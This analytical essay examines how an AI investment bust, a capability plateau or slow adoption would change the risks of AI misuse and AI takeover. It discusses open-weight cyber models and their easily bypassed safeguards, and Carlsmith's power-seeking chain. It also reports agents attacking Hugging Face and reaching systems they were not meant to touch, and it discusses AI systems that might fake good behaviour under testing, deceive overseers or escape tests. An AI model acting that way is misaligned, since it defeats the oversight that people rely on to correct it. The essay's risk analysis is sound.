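The largest companies had barely changed their spending plans by early December. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital expenditure that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected for 2026:

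| Forecast made in | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January | Over $640 billion |
| July | $720–745 billion |
| October | $720–740 billion |

The small drop in October came from Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, including a record $210 billion in the third quarter. Their forecasts therefore implied spending roughly another $205–225 billion between October and December, when the shares fell.

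Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in value in one day but did not change its planned spending for the year, and it expects to spend significantly more in 2027 (Love and Soper, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, 2026). Bank of America thinks the big cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion that year and fall $163 billion short of the cash they need (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). That shortfall would make them more dependent on lenders, so a second fall in value in 2027 could have a much bigger effect than the first.

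The change affected OpenAI more. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion. By the end of October some investors had reduced their commitments and the target was about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). It had secured $11 billion by then. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that the round was still open on 1 December and that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. But OpenAI had already raised $122 billion that year, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra while investors were hesitating.

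Others showed no sign of slowing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that "America must win the global AI competition", according to the L.A. Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*.

### The calls to slow down had other causes

Some developers did want to go slower, but mostly because AI was improving so fast. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The signatories included Amodei, several chief scientists and company co-founders. Critics called them naive about China, or accused them of wanting rules that would protect their own companies. Others asked why they needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves, as The AI Daily Brief's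 *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recounts.

That last criticism has an answer in the race model. A developer that slows down alone may lose the race to a less careful rival, but an agreement lets all developers take more precautions without changing who is ahead. The agreement works only if each developer can check that the others are keeping to it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September before the worst of the fall, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

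1. Developers give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it would be to check compliance.

The first step would make the other two easier to check. Anthropic committed to it alone, and OpenAI followed.

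Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It calls for laws that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly new models can help build their successors, and hold back models whose safeguards are inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

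Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no security incident had caused the delay. If its lead over other American developers is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The formula *s* = Δ/*e* describes this kind of choice, in which a leader uses part of its lead to be more careful. Exame reports that Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion, so it could afford to wait. Waiting would have been much harder if it had been running out of money.

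In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that Anthropic's example makes the race safer overall. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good safety practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi argues that if the copied practices are still inadequate, running a safety race alongside the capability race is not worth it. He also reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

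Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi asks whether he would still oppose a pause that included every country and developer. Better monitoring and diplomacy could change Amodei's mind if he objects only because China might not join, but not if he objects because he believes AI can be built safely and its benefits are too great to delay.

### Would a bust help or hurt people who want restraint?

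Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, written after GPT-5's disappointing launch, expects AI progress to survive a bust but fears for AI policy. His argument is roughly this:

1. People who warn about powerful AI earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected.
2. Many policymakers would take a bust as proof that they had been wrong, even if the models were still improving.
3. Policies against catastrophic risk depend on policymakers believing in fast progress, so they would lose support first.
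4. Populists opposed to AI would gain influence, because they could dismiss the experts who had warned about it.

He advises experts whose predictions depended heavily on AI investment to say little until the conversation recovers. He adds that a small bust could help if it led policymakers to stop judging AI by its products, from which they can learn little about the models companies use internally.

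The second step may be the weakest, at least in 2026. Policymakers could see new models and a serious AI security incident while share prices were falling, and in early December lawmakers in Washington and many states were drafting new rules. The fourth step fits better, since hostility to data centres became an election issue, though that hostility had built up before the worst losses. People had also attacked the credibility of warnings before any crash. In July, the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* described Amodei as the "boy who cried wolf" of AI. A crash during a real plateau would be a much harder test for people who give such warnings.

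Todd warned in 2024 that a crash could reduce funding for AI safety. Some of the largest donors hold shares in AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, and a crash would probably hit their other investments too, so their wealth could halve. Some hold AI shares deliberately so that they will have more money if AI advances quickly and more safety work is needed. This works if share prices and capability move together. In a bust without a plateau, they would have less money while the danger kept growing.

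In the autumn of 2026, the effect depended on which shares a donor owned. Love and Soper report that Meta's shares fell 10% in the days after its October results. Anthropic's listing in November, by contrast, let its early backers turn their stakes into money they could donate, once they were free to sell.

The AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen sees a crash as an opportunity. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, he argues that developers short of money would have less political influence, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about wasted money and the harm AI had done. He wants to fund a movement outside AI safety before a crash, because he thinks safety researchers have worked too closely with the laboratories to lead it. He thinks waiting for a frightening accident is a worse plan, partly because an accident serious enough to convince people would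 mean AI was already very powerful.

Leicht and Ellen agree that a bust would weaken developers politically and strengthen their opponents, but disagree about whether those opponents would make the world safer. Rules on product liability or the use of people's data could pass without anyone believing in powerful AI, but most would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Limits on compute would do more, and local restrictions on data centres might too. Voters approved such restrictions in nearly all of November's ballots, although a developer could respond by building in another country.

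## What would each do to the danger of misuse?

Someone who wants to cause large-scale harm with AI needs a capable enough model, access to it, money to run it, and a poorly defended target. A capability plateau would limit what the model can do. Slow adoption would mostly affect how well targets defend themselves, and an investment bust could change access, cost and defence together.

Most of the figures concern cyber attacks, because researchers can test hacking on simulated networks, whereas nobody can safely test a biological weapon.

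### A plateau would let open-weight models catch up

A company that keeps its model's weights (the trained parameters) private can choose its customers, watch for suspicious requests and ban people. Developers restrict their best hacking models even further. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, and the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic also makes organisations register to use its most cyber-capable models.

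These controls lose much of their value once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access in the meantime. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

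Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers have reported similar results for earlier open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by testers at the non-profit SaferAI.

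For misuse, the important question is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on short tasks that each test one skill, and on simulated company networks that a model must work through step by step. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI have made their own comparisons.

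| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, single skills | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, single skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
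| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 to 6 months |

Epoch AI's published figure is longer, apparently because Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model, instead of from the model's release. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI gives less weight to its network results because they come from fewer tests.

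If frontier capability stopped rising on 4 December 2026 and the lag of open-weight models stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match the best closed models between early April and early July 2027.

Epoch's scores allow a rough check. In October the best closed models scored 171 on its cyber index and the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart. The best closed score had risen 14 points between March and September. If open-weight models improved at that pace from the end of August, they would close the 11-point gap by late January 2027. Matching the closed models released in November would take a little longer. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so these dates could easily be off by a few months.

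The lag might also change. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3 has since come within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index. If the plateau came from a shortage of money or ideas, the followers might slow down too, though knowing that the level was reachable would help them.

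While the frontier keeps moving, the lag before comparable models become public gives defenders a head start. Anthropic let trusted defenders use Claude Mythos Preview months before comparable models were public, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In a plateau, defenders would lose that advantage within months, because attackers could download a model as good as theirs. But attackers' models would also have stopped improving, so defenders could work through the weaknesses those models can find without a stronger model exposing new ones every few months. A long plateau should therefore favour defenders eventually, after a dangerous period in which the capability has spread and most of the repairs are unfinished.

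### The price of a fixed ability keeps falling

Attackers also benefit from falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls thirteenfold a year, or about 47% a quarter. Stewart reports that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. The rate depends heavily on the task. An older Epoch AI analysis found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

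One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt at it with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85, and GLM-5.2 got equally far for an estimated $46. If the cost of matching Opus 4.5's performance fell by 47% a quarter, an attempt would cost about $6.70 after one year and 53 cents after two. Better chips alone, improving at 49% a year, would bring it down to about $57 in the first year. The rest of the decline would have to come from more efficient models and competition, and could slow if researchers ran out of ideas.

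A criminal also needs much less reliability than a company does. If each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *V*, attacking pays whenever

*p* > *c* / *V*

If a successful attack earned a hypothetical $10,000, attacks costing $85 each would break even when about one in 120 succeeded, and attacks costing $6.70 each when about one in 1,500 did. Criminals have other costs, such as collecting the money and avoiding arrest, so the real break-even rates are higher. But cheaper attempts still make it profitable to attack small organisations that weren't worth attacking before. This would happen even during a plateau, because existing abilities can keep getting cheaper after the best models stop improving.

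### Slow adoption leaves targets exposed

A general slowdown in AI adoption would hold back defenders more than attackers. A hospital that wants AI to help defend its network faces the usual delays, while a criminal group can start with a few people and a downloaded model.

How much this matters depends on which part of the defence is slow. A small number of skilled people can find and repair a flaw in widely used software, and they have adopted AI quickly. But a repair protects an organisation only after someone there installs it.

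PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites whose language can be identified, shows the difference. In October 2026, after several researchers had used AI to develop a way of attacking it, a team led by an OpenAI initiative wrote fixes for two flaws. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install them immediately or go offline. The internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws after the announcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. AI had sped up the discovery and repair of the flaws, but millions of website owners still had to act.

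Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites Verizon's annual report, which found that exploiting software flaws was the most common way into organisations, used in 31% of breaches. The load on defenders is also growing. Google researchers found that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed each month had doubled in 2026, though Epoch AI thinks part of a similar rise in its own data comes from more people looking for bugs.

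Slow adoption does protect companies in one way, because an AI agent with access to a company's accounts gives attackers something new to trick or take over. Several American banks have been blocking AI agents from customers' accounts, even when the customers had given permission. But this caution doesn't protect the old software that most organisations already run.

### A bust cannot recall published weights

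An investment bust would leave surplus chips that anyone could rent cheaply. This would hardly matter for a single attack, because running a model already costs so little. It would help attackers more with adapting a model, which takes much more computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing its models' cyber abilities, discusses how states could train open-weight models further into very powerful cyber weapons. States can already afford this, but cheap computing would let smaller groups afford it too.

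The effect on closed models could be more serious. Developers pay for staff to vet customers, monitor use and test safeguards, and most of this work brings in no sales. A developer short of money might cut this work, or approve customers for its restricted models with fewer checks. A revenue shortfall could create the same temptation even without a crash. If a developer went bankrupt, its unpublished weights would be among its most valuable assets, and a buyer might guard them less carefully. Laying off security staff would also make the weights easier to steal. There is little evidence of any of this so far.

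A bust could also slow the supply of new open-weight models. China's six leading AI companies, several of which publish their weights, together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If they lost funding, some might start charging for their best models or stop training new ones. Open-weight models would then lag further behind the best closed ones, which might limit misuse more than any other effect of a bust.

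The models already published would remain available, and AISI points out that their developers can no longer strengthen the safeguards on them. After a bust in 2027, everyone would therefore still have access to a model at least as capable as GLM-5.3, while governments and companies might have less money to spend on defending against misuse.

### How much harm has there been?

Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber attack. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on what journalists or security firms choose to publicise. But a survey of individuals can miss attacks on companies, and GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks by September.

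Reports of attacks rose sharply in October. According to the Center for AI Safety, Reuters reported that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described a hacker who had used an AI tool against hundreds of organisations. The public log *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, and 80 in all of 2025. AI did some of the attack work itself in 45% of the 2026 cases, up from 16% in 2025. The true increase may be smaller, because the log counts published reports, and reporters and security firms were paying far more attention to AI by 2026.

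Both sets of data are compatible with Saxe's view that AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to fix bugs in bulk and monitor networks. That advantage came partly from defenders getting the best models first, so the data from before September are weak evidence about a period when attackers have them too.

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site published in 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. Some had the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

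So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. It would have been likely to find one only if AI had more than tripled the success rate. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

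The trial's implications for later models depend on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill and practice, improved written advice would help only a little, and scores on biology tests would make the danger look greater than it is. If the advice was wrong, or the novices couldn't tell which part of it to follow, a better model could help a lot. Because the trial tested novices, it doesn't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training, who might need advice on only one or two difficult steps.

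If AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, the trial would have measured roughly the most help a novice could get from AI. But progress continued, and SaferAI has since found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. A plateau starting in December 2026 would cap capabilities well above those of the models in the trial, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

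## What would each do to the danger of AI takeover?

Misuse starts with a person who wants to cause harm. A takeover could start with people who want nothing of the kind, if they build a capable AI system whose goals differ from theirs and then lose control of it. Four things would have to happen:

1. AI systems become able enough to take power from humans.
2. People put them where they can act, or they get there without permission.
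3. They pursue power against human wishes.
4. Nobody stops them.

A plateau, slow adoption and an investment bust each act on different links in this chain.

### Carlsmith's version of the chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put rough probabilities on a similar chain of steps. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Each estimate below assumes the earlier steps have happened, and all cover the period up to 2070.

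| Step | Estimate | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Able enough |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Able enough; placed to act |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, yet look attractive to use | 40% | Placed to act; pursue power |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Pursue power |
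| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | Nobody stops them |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | What a takeover would cost |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls the figures unstable. His low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also warns that splitting the estimate into many steps can make the total too low, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%) also gave him about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his answers consistent.

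A capability plateau and an investment bust both affect the first step, which requires that the systems be possible and affordable to build. A bust mainly delays that step, because a system that nobody can pay for in 2030 may be affordable in 2035, once chips are cheaper and investors have returned. Weak revenue also reduces the incentive to build, though Carlsmith lists many motives besides profit, including national power, prestige and keeping up with a rival.

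None of these events makes it easier to give an AI system the goals its makers want. Developers mostly select systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. That problem would remain when progress resumed.

### A worked example

*All the numbers in this example are invented.* Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that able enough systems exist by 2035. If they do, there is a 0.8 chance that they are in a position to act, and then a 0.1 chance that they seek power and nobody stops them. The chance of a takeover by 2035 is

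0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4.8%

To see what slow adoption does, we have to look inside the 0.8. Suppose systems can get into position through wide use in the economy, with a chance of 0.5, or through use inside the companies that develop them, with a chance of 0.6. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8

If slow adoption cuts the first chance from 0.5 to 0.1, the total falls only from 0.8 to 0.64.

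| Case | Able enough | In a position to act | Seek power, and nobody stops them | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035, no shock | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.8% |
| By 2035, slow adoption | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 3.8% |
| By 2035, investment bust | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| By 2035, lasting plateau | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| By 2050, no shock | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.4% |
| By 2050, after a bust in the 2020s | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.4% |
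| By 2050, plateau still holding | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4% |

The bust lowers the risk of a takeover by 2035 but leaves the risk of one by 2050 unchanged, because developers have caught up by then. The plateau lowers both risks, as long as it lasts and started below the dangerous level of capability.

If AI stopped improving after it became capable enough for a takeover, the first factor would be 1 and the chance of a takeover would be 8%, higher than in any row of the table. People might then have years to study systems that were no longer changing, which could reduce the last factor. But nobody knows where the dangerous level of capability is, so if progress stopped, people would not know whether AI had already reached it.

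### Why a takeover does not need customers

An AI system with few users could still do a lot of harm. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it moves from testing into a position of real-world influence, even if its influence consists of people following its instructions. By that definition, a model that writes its developer's training code is deployed, whether or not anyone can buy it. It also works close to the things a power-seeking system would most try to control, including large amounts of compute, its own weights and the training of its successors.

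Carlsmith also describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a training environment and gains influence nobody intended. In 2026, AI agents in tests and in training reached external computer systems that their developers had not meant them to touch.

How much developers rely on their own models has become clearer this year. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and got a date of mid-2027 for Claude leading Anthropic's research and the end of 2027 for near-complete automation, but these dates are far beyond the few months of data they are based on.

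METR, which found that Anthropic's pace of improving its models had roughly doubled, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to without that help, instead of twice as fast.

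This evidence calls for caution. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So far, people have mostly used it as an assistant.

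Anthropic staff using its best internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made a little over half of the work 12 times as fast and did not change the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

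OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. That was up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its headcount. OpenAI stresses that humans are still central to the work, and heavy use doesn't prove that research is going faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far developers have automated their research.

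Even on the cautious reading, developers were using their best models widely and early, without waiting for customers. Weak sales could encourage this, because chips that customers aren't using are available for research. A severe bust would have the opposite effect, because a company short of money would have to ration its researchers' use of AI. At $2,400 a day, a researcher uses about $600,000 worth of AI in a working year, although that costs OpenAI less than it would cost a customer.

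### The case that slow diffusion protects us

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best argument against this picture in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Many people who fear a takeover assume that a capable enough system will get power one way or another, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that capable systems can be kept from getting dangerous amounts of power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

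1. Organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work.
2. A badly controlled system costs its owner money, and regulators are strictest where mistakes would do most harm, so adoption is slowest in the most dangerous places.
3. People can limit what a system is able to do without fully solving the problem of its goals. They can audit it, monitor it, restrict its access and install automatic shut-offs, as they do with other hazardous technology.
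4. Because all this takes years, people can find and fix failures while no system has enough power for a failure to be catastrophic.

They illustrate the first step with a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

If they are right, slow adoption is a safeguard even if capability never plateaus. Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He expects that if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right goals, companies will struggle to sell them, and we won't see lots of robots killing people's cats. He notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which he dates to 2017, cost the company about $20 billion directly, which is a strong incentive to be careful.

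The first objection is that a good record at unimportant work may be weak evidence that a system is safe with important work. A system that understood it was being tested, and wanted power later, would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. The paperclip robot is easy to catch because it is foolish. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They may be right about systems less cunning than their overseers, but it is hard to be confident about more cunning ones.

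Adoption can be slow on average and still be reckless in a few places. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory. If the chimps could design a vaccine during a pandemic, or win an election for a candidate, somebody would eventually give them what they needed to do it. An AI system that can break into computers may also gain power that nobody granted it.

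I think the most serious objection is that AI research is the exception to slow diffusion.

The usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply when AI developers use their own systems, because the developer, the buyer and the user are the same company. It does not have to persuade a hospital or wait for an insurer. In the worked example, if systems could get into a position to take over only through the wider economy, slow adoption would cut the chance of a takeover from 3% to 0.6%. If they could also do so through developers' own use, slow adoption would cut the chance only from 4.8% to 3.8%.

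Defenders of Narayanan and Kapoor's view have two good answers. First, AI research has its own bottlenecks, including slow experiments and the judgment to choose between them, and METR found models weakest at judgment. Second, a handful of developers should be easier to govern than millions of businesses. Embedded evaluators and compulsory waiting periods, which Amodei has proposed, would deliberately slow adoption inside the laboratories. Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, when AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. Such rules protect people only if developers apply them on time. In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but according to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November report that it probably had.

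The evidence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if the speed-up at Anthropic stayed near twofold while AI took on more of the work, if better models kept failing at research judgment, and if monitoring caught misbehaviour while it was still minor. It would favour their critics if AI began making major contributions to training without human help and the pace rose again, or if systems that had passed their tests misbehaved once they had more access. METR already saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

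### What a delay is worth

In the worked example, a bust leaves the risk by 2050 at 6.4% because nothing else changes. If people used the extra years to halve the chance that systems seek power and nobody stops them, the risk would fall to 3.2%. A delay also has some value in itself, since people would have more years before the danger arrived, but most of its value depends on how they use those years.

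Suppose dangerous systems are *T* years away, a bust delays them by *d* years, and making them safe would take *W* years of research at today's rate. If *r* is the future rate of safety research compared with today's, the work is finished in time when

(*T* + *d*) × *r* ≥ *W*

Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is six years away without a delay (*T* = 6) and that the safety research needed would take ten years at today's pace (*W* = 10). A four-year delay is then just enough if research continues at that pace. If the bust also cuts safety research by a third, the delay has to be nine years. A crash could shrink the fortunes that fund some of this research, so it might give researchers more time but less money to use it.

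The rate of safety research can also rise. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and researchers changing teams, and it grew faster after the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody knows how much safer the extra work made OpenAI's models. AI may also speed up capability research more than safety research, in which case *T* would shrink faster than *r* grew. Chan and colleagues want developers to measure whether this is happening.

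Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give "warning shots", such as lying to their overseers or escaping from a test, before stronger ones become dangerous. Delay is most useful after such warnings, when researchers have real examples to study and other people have a reason to listen to them. If dangerous systems would otherwise arrive eighteen months after the first serious warnings, progress at a third of the pace would stretch that gap to four and a half years.

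However, Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough. Developers can recognise a problem without solving it, and some fixes only hide it. For example, penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they are better at predicting when someone will catch them.

People may also waste a delay because they misread it. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that if the AI boom is a bubble, language models are not on the path to human-level AI, so there is more time to prepare. It also predicts that the public would dismiss warnings as sales talk and that funders and young researchers would move on. That worry is reasonable, but the extra time is doubtful, because the same post accepts that AI could transform the economy while its makers fail to profit. A commenter estimated that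 a bust might leave the leading developers with a third of the compute they would otherwise have by 2031, which is a delay of about a year at the growth rate in that estimate.

Brookings made a similar mistake about timing. In July 2025 it concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve the problem of aligning AI systems' goals, because it saw no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research as well as even an ordinary technician. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Brookings did recommend continuing research on misbehaving models, which is sound advice however quickly AI advances.

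A bust and a plateau would also affect safety research differently. A bust delays systems built with known methods, so most of what safety researchers learn during the delay should still apply when those systems are built. A plateau might last much longer, but it would probably end when somebody found a new method, and safety techniques designed for today's language models might not work on systems built with it.
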